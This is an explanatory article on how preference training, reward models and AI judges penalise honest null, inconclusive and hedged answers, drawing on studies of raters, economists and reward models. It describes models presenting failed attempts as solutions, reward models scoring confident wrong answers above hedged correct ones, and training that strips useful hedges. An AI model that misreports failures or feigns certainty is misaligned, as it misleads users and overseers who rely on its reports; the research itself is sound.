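# Training AI models to report null and ambiguous results when preference data favours decisive answers

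## Null, inconclusive and ambiguous results, and how preference training works

Large language models first learn to predict text, then go through further training that shapes how they answer. Much of this further training is based on preferences. A person or another model compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the training makes answers like it more common. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If judges mark down disappointing answers, such as a report that a test found no effect or that an attempt failed, the model learns to avoid them even when they are true.

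Two reports on the same medical trial reached different conclusions about whether a drug worked. In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham ran Study 329, in which 275 adolescents with major depression took the antidepressant paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. The investigators' 2001 article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective", as Doshi (2015) recounts in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the original data using the outcomes specified in advance in the protocol, and found no benefit. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, and the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the paroxetine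 group. The 2001 article has nevertheless been cited 451 times, and its journal attached an expression of concern only in September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

The reanalysis supports a stronger statement than "we did not find anything". The trial's planners had set 4 points as a difference large enough to matter clinically and, as Le Noury and colleagues note, chose the number of patients to give an 80% chance of detecting it. If one treats the groups as independent, the published figures give a range of about −0.7 to 3.9 points for the true difference between paroxetine and placebo, which just excludes 4. But the trial may have been poor at detecting drugs that work. Imipramine did not beat placebo either, and for that reason a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, whom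 Doshi quotes, described Study 329 in 2002 as a "failed trial".

### Four cases

That doubt separates null results from inconclusive ones, which the literature often lumps together, along with ambiguous requests and failed attempts. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent whether yesterday's change made a program slower. The agent might time both versions a thousand times and establish that any slowdown is below 1%. This is a null result, meaning that a test able to detect the effect, bug or relation found it to be absent or too small to matter. If the timings vary so much that they fit both a 20% slowdown and a 20% speed-up, the result is inconclusive, because the evidence does not settle the question. The request may also be ambiguous, since "slower" could mean a longer wait for each user or fewer users served per minute. And if the new version does not compile, the agent has measured nothing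 and can report only a failed attempt.

Null and inconclusive results are the easiest to confuse with each other, because papers tend to report both as "no statistically significant difference". For example, two studies might both estimate an effect at 0.02, in units where 0.2 is the smallest effect that matters, but have different standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate.

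| | Standard error 0.03 | Standard error 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the effect | about −0.04 to 0.08 | about −0.57 to 0.61 |
| p-value against zero effect | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Support for "no effect" over "an effect of 0.2" (likelihood ratio) | about 50 million to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| An effect of 0.2 is | ruled out | still possible |

The p-values are misleading here. The noisy study has the higher one, which a careless reader takes as stronger evidence of no effect, but its data hardly distinguish between no effect and an effect of 0.2. According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, around half of scientific papers misreport non-significant results as showing no effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that even several large replication projects counted two non-significant results in a row as a successful replication,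 although anyone can get that outcome by using small enough samples.

*Conditional equivalence testing* offers a rule for sorting results. The analyst first computes a confidence interval for the effect, usually at 95%. If the interval excludes zero, the result is positive. If it includes zero, the analyst computes a second interval and checks whether all of it lies within the range of effects too small to matter. If it does, the result is negative (a null result, in the sense used here). Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The second interval is normally a 90% one because, as Halsey explains, the check amounts to two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range, each at the 5% level.

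The verdict depends on the range. For the precise study above, the 90% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, so it rules out an effect of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. A report of "no effect" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the size of effect that the test could have excluded.

Inconclusive results are easy to overstate in either direction. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) print two abstracts of one breast cancer trial with 400 patients. The original abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B". Researchers who study spin, the practice of presenting results as better than they are, rewrote it at nearly the same length to conclude that treatment A was "not more effective". The trial's main estimate was a hazard ratio of 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the rate of disease progression under treatment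 A may have been anywhere from 26% lower to 14% higher. The rewritten abstract is more honest, but it also goes slightly beyond the data, which do not show which treatment works better.

More evidence about the world may not resolve an ambiguous question, because the problem lies in the request. OpenAI (2025) gives examples in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. If a user asks for "the roster of the giants" with no other context, the model should ask which team the user means or cover them all, since there are Giants in San Francisco, New York and Tokyo. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, state that assumption and answer. The two requests differ in how likely a guess is to be wrong and how bad a wrong guess would be for the user.

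A failed attempt often reveals little about the question itself. For example, a model that cannot find a proof has not shown that none exists. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) study failed attempts using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They use the term "failure disclosure" for when a model acknowledges that its attempted solution failed. They distinguish this from correctness and from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Two models can fail equally often while one admits its failures and the other presents wrong expressions as solutions.

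### What "underrated" means

Calling an answer underrated requires a standard for where it should rank. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) propose one in *One Bias After Another* for judges competent to assess the question. It uses "hedged" for answers that signal doubt with wording such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, which should score at least as high as a hedged wrong one, with the direct wrong answer at the bottom. OpenAI's Model Spec uses nearly the same order and places "no answer" between the hedged right answer and the hedged wrong one.

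A well-supported null result belongs at the top of this order. "Any slowdown is below 1%" is a direct answer, as confident as the claim of a slowdown would be, and it needs no hedge beyond its stated margin. A judge who marks it down because it is a null result is making an error.

Preferences about hedging are more a matter of taste. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia gains nothing from "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it is Canberra", so a judge may reasonably prefer the plain version. That doesn't justify preferring a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one, but the reward models (models trained to score answers) that Fein and colleagues tested scored the wrong answer above the correct one more often, on average, when the correct one was hedged.

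Inconclusive results are awkward to rank. When "the evidence does not settle this" is accurate, it should rank highest, though it can look like a hedged version of a better answer. A confident yes or no should not beat it, even if that answer later turns out to be true, because the evidence available at the time did not justify it. A grader with only an answer key would still reward the lucky guess. An honest report can add which way the evidence leans. If the evidence does settle the question, saying that it does not should get a low mark.

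Whether a judge is wrong to prefer a decisive answer to an ambiguous question depends on what the asker loses. A reply that asks for clarification or sets out the possible readings is underrated if it scores below one that silently picks a reading when the context gives no reason to pick it. In the Rochester case, a judge can rightly mark down the clarifying question.

Failed attempts are different again because they should score lower than successes, since the user wanted a solution. In the Model Spec's example of a hard competition mathematics problem, OpenAI counts a correct solution as compliant, an admission of failure after several real attempts as a minor issue, and a confident wrong solution as a violation. Declaring the problem too hard without trying is also a violation. An honest admission of failure after a real attempt is therefore underrated when it scores no better than a false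 claim of success, but an admission without a real attempt deserves little credit.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Preference training starts with a prompt and two answers, and a rater chooses between them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of such choices. In one of them, MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could also declare a tie. Developers commonly keep only the majority's verdict, so the data passed to the next stage records which answer won, but not whether it was right or merely sounded sure.

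Developers then train a reward model on these verdicts, so that they can score answers which no person has read. They usually take an existing language model and add an output that produces a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model that starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model, and makes one pass over the human preference data. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

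P(A over B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula by assuming that every answer has a positive strength and that its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the score gives the logistic form. Answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning. An answer that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins about 88% of the time.

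Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the score as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measure of value. If raters favour decisive answers for reasons other than correctness, the best-fitting scores will include that preference.

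In the last stage the model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. Pushed far enough, this can lead to odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the quantity to maximise:

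average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ sets how heavily training penalises that movement. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(reward/τ). An answer that the starting model rarely gives therefore stays rare unless its reward is much higher than that of other answers. A smaller τ increases the effect of any given difference in reward.

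An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, and it can take the place of a human judge. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes one that OpenAI uses for evaluation, in which GPT-5 Thinking reads a conversation, the Model Spec and a short rubric, then gives a score from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe sample five scores, take the median, and count 6 or 7 as compliant. Developers can also use AI judges to produce preference labels for training.

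For some tasks, developers can train models without preference data by using an outcome reward, which depends only on whether a checker accepts the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a Countdown expression reaches its target. Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, 2026). Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the group provides no learning signal.

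Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a Countdown puzzle and two succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25, so each success receives a score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A failed attempt that ends with "this does not reach the target" receives the same −0.6 as one that claims to have solved the puzzle. *Range-GRPO* (2026) notes that the algorithm applies this score to every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) in the answer, so the admission gets the same score as the faulty arithmetic before it.

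The standard form of GRPO includes the drift penalty. Several recent recipes for training reasoning models omit it, as did Feng and colleagues in their main experiments. The reward in those experiments also gave no direct credit for admitting failure. Without the penalty, no term in the objective pulls the policy back towards its initial reporting habits.

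## How people judge hedged answers and null findings

Preference training relies on people choosing between answers, so a penalty on honest uncertainty may come from those choices. Researchers have looked for this penalty in existing preference data, in experiments that change how sure an answer sounds, and in studies of how people treat advice. People often rate language lower when it signals doubt, but the effect in preference data is mostly small and depends heavily on the wording and the setting. The best evidence on null findings comes from economists who judged descriptions of research, and no one appears to have run the same test on people who rate AI answers.

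### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often hedges appear in four public preference datasets used to train an open reward model, including OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

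Zhou and colleagues also expected annotators to prefer emphatic certainty, but found no such preference. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and annotators chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They also preferred plain texts to hedged ones. This is mildly good news for null results, which can be stated plainly, as in "the change had no measurable effect on speed."

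The effect is small. Every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so the figures imply that annotators chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 9% gap between hedged and plain texts corresponds to a score difference of 0.1 to 0.2, depending on whether the 9% is a ratio or a gap in percentage points. But optimisation can enlarge this difference. If τ, the weight on the drift penalty, is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the plain answer against the hedged one by 2.6 to 6.

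A more serious problem is that Zhou and colleagues did not hold correctness fixed, and models' hedged answers tend to be wrong more often. When the same researchers put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of emphatic ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 64.0% of hedged answers wrong and 40.2% of unhedged ones. A rater who cared only about correctness would therefore reject hedged answers more often than unhedged ones.

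Suppose a rater always picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct, and otherwise tosses a coin. With the error rates from *Wrong with Confidence*, and if errors in the two answers are independent, this rater would choose the hedged answer over the unhedged one about 38% of the time, despite having no preference about hedging. That is a larger penalty than the one in the preference datasets. The comparison is rough, because many texts in those datasets have no single right answer and real raters often cannot tell which answer is correct. Still, it means the dataset figures do not establish that people underrate correct hedged answers.

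Hedging is a poor sign of error, though a rater who can't check the facts might still rely on it. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, while 11.1% of right answers had one. A rater who relied on hedges would miss most of the errors and penalise some of the models' more careful correct answers.

The preference also changes direction between datasets. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that finds recurring patterns, to identify how paired answers differ. A language model described each difference in words, and a regression estimated how much that difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

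| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit (users' preferences between replies) | Answers definitively, without qualification | +8 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
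| Community Alignment (also about values) | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| LMArena (a site where users vote between models) | Refuses the request | −31 |

The HH-RLHF result is weaker evidence of a penalty on uncertainty than it looks, because the feature combines honest doubt with dodging the question. Movva and colleagues suggest that the raters wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, and warn that a model trained on the raters' choices may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether. In PRISM, whose participants were encouraged to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, people disliked definitive opinions but disliked silence more. The large LMArena penalty mostly reflects votes against models that correctly refused toxic requests, so it is weak evidence of how people judge a model that declines because it does not know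 the answer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that human voters leaned slightly against answers that favoured concrete structure over "embracing uncertainty", which suggests a small tolerance for uncertainty.

Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding, before the analysis. Their results therefore concern advice and opinion, and do not show how people judge a report that a bug is absent or that a test found no effect.

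### Assertive and cautious versions

In ordinary preference data, an answer's tone varies with its content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to vary the tone deliberately. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They added a hidden instruction to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if the model did not know the topic. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity.

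The cautious outputs received the lowest quality ratings. Across outputs, assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that people reward assertiveness or that they perceive good answers as assertive. The question's wording makes the correlation harder to interpret, because workers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is likely to be persuasive.

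The cautious instruction changed the content of answers as well as their tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of one model said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A reader who marks that answer down is reacting to the missing recipe as much as to the lack of confidence. The instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

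Hosking and colleagues checked a subset of outputs for factual errors themselves and compared the error rates they found with those the crowd workers reported.

| Version | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers thought that cautious outputs had more factual errors than the baseline and that assertive outputs had fewer, while the researchers found the opposite. Crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious outputs, but at less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. Caution may prompt people to check, or it may merely make them suspicious. In either case, people notice a model's errors more often when it expresses doubt than when it sounds sure.

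The researchers checked only 300 outputs for each type of error, or about 60 per version if they spread them evenly, so the drop from 20.3% to 12.5% could be chance. They also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They suggest that the cautious outputs contained fewer errors because those outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. The gap between the crowd's ratings and the researchers' is easier to trust, because it differs so much between the cautious and assertive versions.

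In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowd workers marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, and other workers gave each output an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other error, and factual errors lowered it much less. The likely reason is that factual errors take time to check. Workers agreed closely on what was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on what was a factual error (0.64).

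Under the workers' instructions, a poor attempt at a reasonable request did not count as a refusal. An honest report of failure after a real attempt, such as "I could not find the cause", would therefore not have been labelled a refusal, although it looks a lot like one at a glance. Hosking and colleagues did not test how such a report would have scored overall.

Hosking and colleagues also found what they call preliminary evidence that training on human preferences may make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs had the same quality ratings, while Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. The two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison indicates that an answer can score well without sounding so assertive.

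### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Psychologists who study human advisers have found that people tend to assume that someone who shows more confidence knows more, a tendency called the confidence heuristic. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) review this work in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* and note that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they cannot easily find out who was right. People who rate AI answers for a living are often in that position, because their job is to choose an answer and move on to the next pair.

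But people can dislike unsure advisers without disliking uncertain advice. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as a baseball game, and then rated it or chose between two advisers. Some advisers said "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win". Others expressed the uncertainty in the forecast itself, for example by giving the Cubs a 57% chance, calling them "more likely" to win, or predicting a range of total points.

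Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones. They did not rate probabilities or ranges lower than definite predictions, and they more often chose advisers who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was the word "probably", which participants disliked even from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

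Gaertig and Simmons later tested whether people also act on uncertain advice, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and, in most of the studies, chose which one to submit for a bonus. In ten of the studies the adviser was a statistical model, which is closer to an AI than a human adviser is. Half of the participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points. The rest also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people followed the advice at least as often when it came with an interval, possibly because the interval let them see when their own guess was outside the plausible range.

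These results suggest that the wording of a null result affects how people judge it. A model could report "I'm not sure, but I don't think the change slowed the program", or that the slowdown lies between −0.4% and 0.8%. Both admit uncertainty, but only the first makes the model sound unsure. If people treat AI answers as they treat sports forecasts, they should prefer the range, which also gives them more information.

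The parallel is weaker for inconclusive results. The advisers in these studies always gave a best guess or said which outcome was more likely, but an honest report that the evidence does not settle a question may do neither. People also expect uncertainty about a game that hasn't been played, whereas someone who asks whether a drug works may assume that an answer exists and that a competent source would know it.

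### How users act on an AI's hedges

People may find hedges useful even if they dislike reading them. Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game in which an AI agent helps players name the capitals of obscure countries. At first, 25 participants saw only how each answer began, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on answers with emphatic openings about 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings just as often. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

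Users treated unhedged answers as confident, but the models that Zhou and colleagues tested gave such answers by default, whether right or wrong. A model that loses its hedges during training therefore seems more certain to users, even if it never claims to be.

Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether their decision had been right. Players gained a point for relying on Marvin when its answer was correct, lost a point for relying on it when it was wrong, and scored zero for looking the answer up. For one group, Marvin hedged only when wrong and was emphatic only when right. These players made the right decision 97% of the time.

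Another group saw five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Their accuracy was 76% in those rounds and recovered only to 86% in the last 30, although Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable by then. They also trusted hedged answers more often than players in the first experiment (9% of the time against 3%), even though every hedged answer they saw was wrong. A final group saw five correct answers with needless hedges. Their accuracy was lower at first, at 66%, but then reached 98%, so in this game needless hedging did less lasting damage than false confidence.

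The groups were small, all the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless players, which may have inflated the results. The game was also designed to make hedges useful. Outside the rounds with planted mistakes, they perfectly separated wrong answers from right ones, which real hedges do much less reliably.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the work on overreliance beyond English. Fluent speakers rated how certain the models' phrases sounded, and the researchers sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Individual raters agreed with the resulting category between 79% and 93% of the time, so even fluent readers do not always interpret a phrase as equally confident.

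*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study of trust in AI, in which hedging made users less confident and less willing to accept answers but did not make them more accurate. Such hedges can lower trust in right and wrong answers alike, without helping users tell them apart. Users who have learned that a model's hedges are uninformative have some reason to dislike them.

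A rater who compares two answers to a single question has little basis for rewarding good hedging. Marvin's players benefited from the contrast between hedged and unhedged answers over many rounds. In a single comparison, the hedge only makes the answer longer and less definite. A rater could sensibly want a model that hedges when it should and still pick the unhedged answer in most pairs.

People may even choose an answer they know to be false. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, paid crowd workers to compare two ChatGPT responses about events too recent for the model to know. The instructions explained that one response contained an admission that the model might not know the answer and the other contained false information. The 71 participants made five choices each and preferred the falsehood in 69.6% of them. In a repeat with 80 people, participants afterwards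 had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen response was true, with a 30-second wait if they got it wrong. They still preferred the falsehood 68.25% of the time. Most of those who chose the falsehood were not fooled, since they judged the sentence correctly 85% of the time.

This result is alarming for anyone who trains models on such choices, but it may not be typical. In the repeat, people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, while the two other education groups chose it 16% and 10% of the time. The groups were small, but a gap this large is odd and suggests that the overall figure depends on who happened to take part. The participants also told the researchers that they valued accuracy over confidence and that an admission of ignorance increased their trust. The study tested reactions to an admission of ignorance, which gave no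 information about the event. A null result does give information, so people might judge it more favourably.

### The null result penalty

The most careful test of how people judge null findings is *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022), which asked 480 researchers at leading economics departments to assess short descriptions of studies. The studies were hypothetical but loosely based on real papers. Each description had two versions, which shared the same design, sample size and standard error but differed in whether the main effect was close to zero or large enough to be statistically significant. In one example, giving $8,000 in aid to students from low-income families raised the share who completed a bachelor's degree by either 1.1 or 6.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 in both versions.

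Each economist read four study descriptions and estimated how likely a named journal was to publish each study. Some also rated the studies' quality, and others rated their importance. To hide the experiment's purpose, Chopra and colleagues randomly varied other details, such as whether professors or PhD students had done the work.

Respondents rated the null versions worse on every measure. They thought them 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a relative fall of about a quarter, and rated their quality 0.37 standard deviations lower and their importance 0.33 lower. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students, and specialists in statistical methods for economics also penalised null results. Only about 35 of the respondents were editors, so the estimate for them is imprecise, but nothing suggests that experience removes the penalty.

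Respondents also expected other researchers to be harsher than they were, applying a quality penalty of 0.46 standard deviations. This expectation might lead even people who doubt that the penalty is fair to apply it. An editor who expects referees to dislike a null result may reject the paper to save time. A paid rater may likewise choose the answer that the employer seems to want.

Two features of the descriptions seem to have enlarged the penalty. One was the use of a p-value instead of a standard error. When descriptions gave a p-value, the penalty on the chance of publication grew by 3.7 percentage points and the quality penalty grew by 0.34 standard deviations. The first estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 0.6 to an increase of 7.9), but the second is clearer. A p-value draws attention to whether a result passed a threshold and away from how precisely the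 study measured the effect.

Some descriptions included a forecast by experts. When the experts had predicted a large effect, a null result's chance of publication fell by a further 6.3 percentage points. The penalty was about the same with a forecast of almost no effect as with no forecast. If journals favoured surprising results, one would expect a forecast of a large effect to reduce the penalty, because a null finding is most informative when experts expected something else.

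Chopra and colleagues consider whether the penalty is justified because a null result is a sign of poor work, but their evidence fits this defence badly. If an effect probably exists, a study that misses it is more likely to have used bad data or a weak design, so null results should look worst when experts had predicted an effect. The quality ratings did not show this pattern, although the estimate is imprecise.

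A follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence of a mistake. In it, 95 PhD students and early-career researchers rated how precisely each study had estimated its main result. They rated the null versions 1.27 standard deviations lower, even though the sample sizes and standard errors were the same. They seem to have assumed that a non-significant result was poorly measured. Precision does not depend on whether the estimate is near zero, so at least part of the penalty reflects an error in statistical reasoning.

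However, not all of the "null" versions were strong null results. In the student aid example, an estimate of 1.1 with a standard error of 2.9 gives a 95% interval from about −4.6 to 6.8 percentage points. That range includes effects large enough to matter, so the study is better described as inconclusive. The significant version is no more precise, with an interval from 0.9 to 12.3, but it shows that the aid helped. Some of the difference in perceived importance may therefore be reasonable. Chopra and colleagues did not include a study large enough to rule out any effect that matters, and a null result from such a study might suffer a smaller penalty.

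The experiment also measured opinions about imaginary studies, and only 3.4% of the economists invited took part. But research on real papers supports its findings. According to Chopra and colleagues, Abel Brodeur and others have found that p-values bunch around the usual thresholds in papers as first submitted, which suggests that authors leave some null results unwritten or unsubmitted. The same research found that referees' recommendations change at those thresholds, so referees seem to filter out null results too.

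### From economists to paid raters

Journals have limited space and compete for attention, which gives economists who judge studies for them a reason to prefer positive findings. Crowd workers who compare two chatbot answers don't have this reason. The person who asked the question may also be hoping for a null result, as when a programmer asks whether an update introduced a security flaw.

The effect of expert forecasts could carry over to raters, though. A user who asks a model to find the bug in a program assumes there is one, much as experts who forecast a large effect expect a study to find one, so a correct report that the program has no bug contradicts the user. If raters behave like the economists, they should penalise null results most when the user assumes there is something to find. They might penalise them little or not at all when the request is neutral, such as when the user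 asks whether the program has a bug.

Crowd workers make a mistake similar to the one about precision. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an output that a model had written for a different request. Workers rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the facts were no worse. The researchers suspect that workers form an overall impression early and that it affects their other judgments. Raters could mark down a disappointing null report for accuracy in the same way. They may also mark it down for being short, since the workers preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive, and there is often less to write about a search that found nothing.

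Unlike the economists, raters of AI answers have some reason to mark down a null result. The economists knew the sample size and the standard error, so the null version gave them no reason to think that the study was less precise. A rater who reads "I found no bug" often can't tell whether the model looked properly. Suppose that half of all programs contain a bug, that half of all reports come from a careful search which finds 80% of bugs, and that the rest come from a careless search which finds none. A report of no bug then lowers the chance that the search was careful from 50% to 37.5%. Marking the report down is therefore a reasonable guess about the quality of the work, but it unfairly penalises every careful search of a program that has no bug.

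No published experiment appears to have asked paid raters to compare an AI's correct null reports with equally sound positive ones. The closest evidence comes from the crowd workers who preferred ChatGPT's falsehoods, but they were judging an admission of ignorance rather than a null result. Existing preference data may be unable to fill this gap because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a dataset can measure a preference only if the paired answers differ in the relevant respect. If models seldom give a well-supported null report in a pair where the other answer claims a finding, raters have few chances to choose between the two.

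A direct test could use the economists' design. Raters would see AI reports of an experiment that differ only in the outcome, with the same method, sample size and precision. Some raters would also see proof that the experiment could have detected the effect, to separate reasonable suspicion of lazy work from dislike of the result. If these raters still scored null results lower, that would be an error, and its size would show how much of the problem comes from the people whose choices train the reward model.

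## How reward models and AI judges score uncertain answers

Reward models learn from human choices, so they can pick up raters' dislike of hedging, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen it. Most reward models tested penalise hedges heavily, and they often score an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Several AI judges make similar mistakes, even when they are given the correct answer. A simple fix removes most of the penalty from reward models, but its developers did not test how a policy trained with the fixed reward model behaves.

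### How a small bias grows

Suppose raters compare two versions of an answer that differ only in a hedge, and choose the plain version 55% of the time, leaving ties aside. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap in scores gives

r_plain − r_hedged = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

The optimal policy scales each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/τ), where τ is the weight on the drift penalty, so training changes the odds as follows:

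new odds of plain against hedged = old odds × e^(0.20/τ)

If τ is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of e^4, or about 55. This is roughly the raters' odds of 55/45 raised to the power of 1/τ, which is 20 here. The table shows the effect on a model that hedges half of its answers before training.

| Weight on the drift penalty (τ) | Increase in the odds of the plain version | Share of answers still hedged |
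|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 45% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 times | 27% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 12% |
| 0.05 | 55 times | 2% |

Useful hedges become rare along with needless ones. If the starting model hedges 80% of the answers it is unsure of and 10% of those it is confident in, those shares fall to about 7% and 0.2% at τ = 0.05. A hedge would still indicate doubt, but most answers the model is unsure of would no longer have one.

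The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, that the preference is equally strong for every prompt, and that training reaches the optimum. If training stops earlier, more hedges remain. The calculation also assumes that the two versions receive the same reward in every other respect. A reward model that gave a higher reward for hedging a wrong answer would preserve some useful hedges, but most reward models do the opposite.

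### Early tests of reward models

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test on an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The model's training data included the preference datasets in which they had counted hedges. They gave it questions about the capitals of countries, each followed by only the opening phrase of an answer, such as "I think it's", with no city named. The model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

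The gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings, if taken literally, means that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The annotators' choices imply a gap of only 0.1 to 0.2. Much of the difference may come from scoring openings on their own, because a reward model trained on complete answers can give odd scores to fragments. The order of the three averages is more believable, since it matches the annotators' choices.

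Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version fine-tuned on instructions produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. This is consistent with reward models discouraging hedging, but comparing finished models cannot show how much of the change the reward model caused.

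In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) controlled for content by comparing two copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. They took answers from RewardBench, a standard set of paired better and worse responses, and added a line to each copy giving a confidence score out of 10. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models picked the worse answer far more often than they did without the scores.

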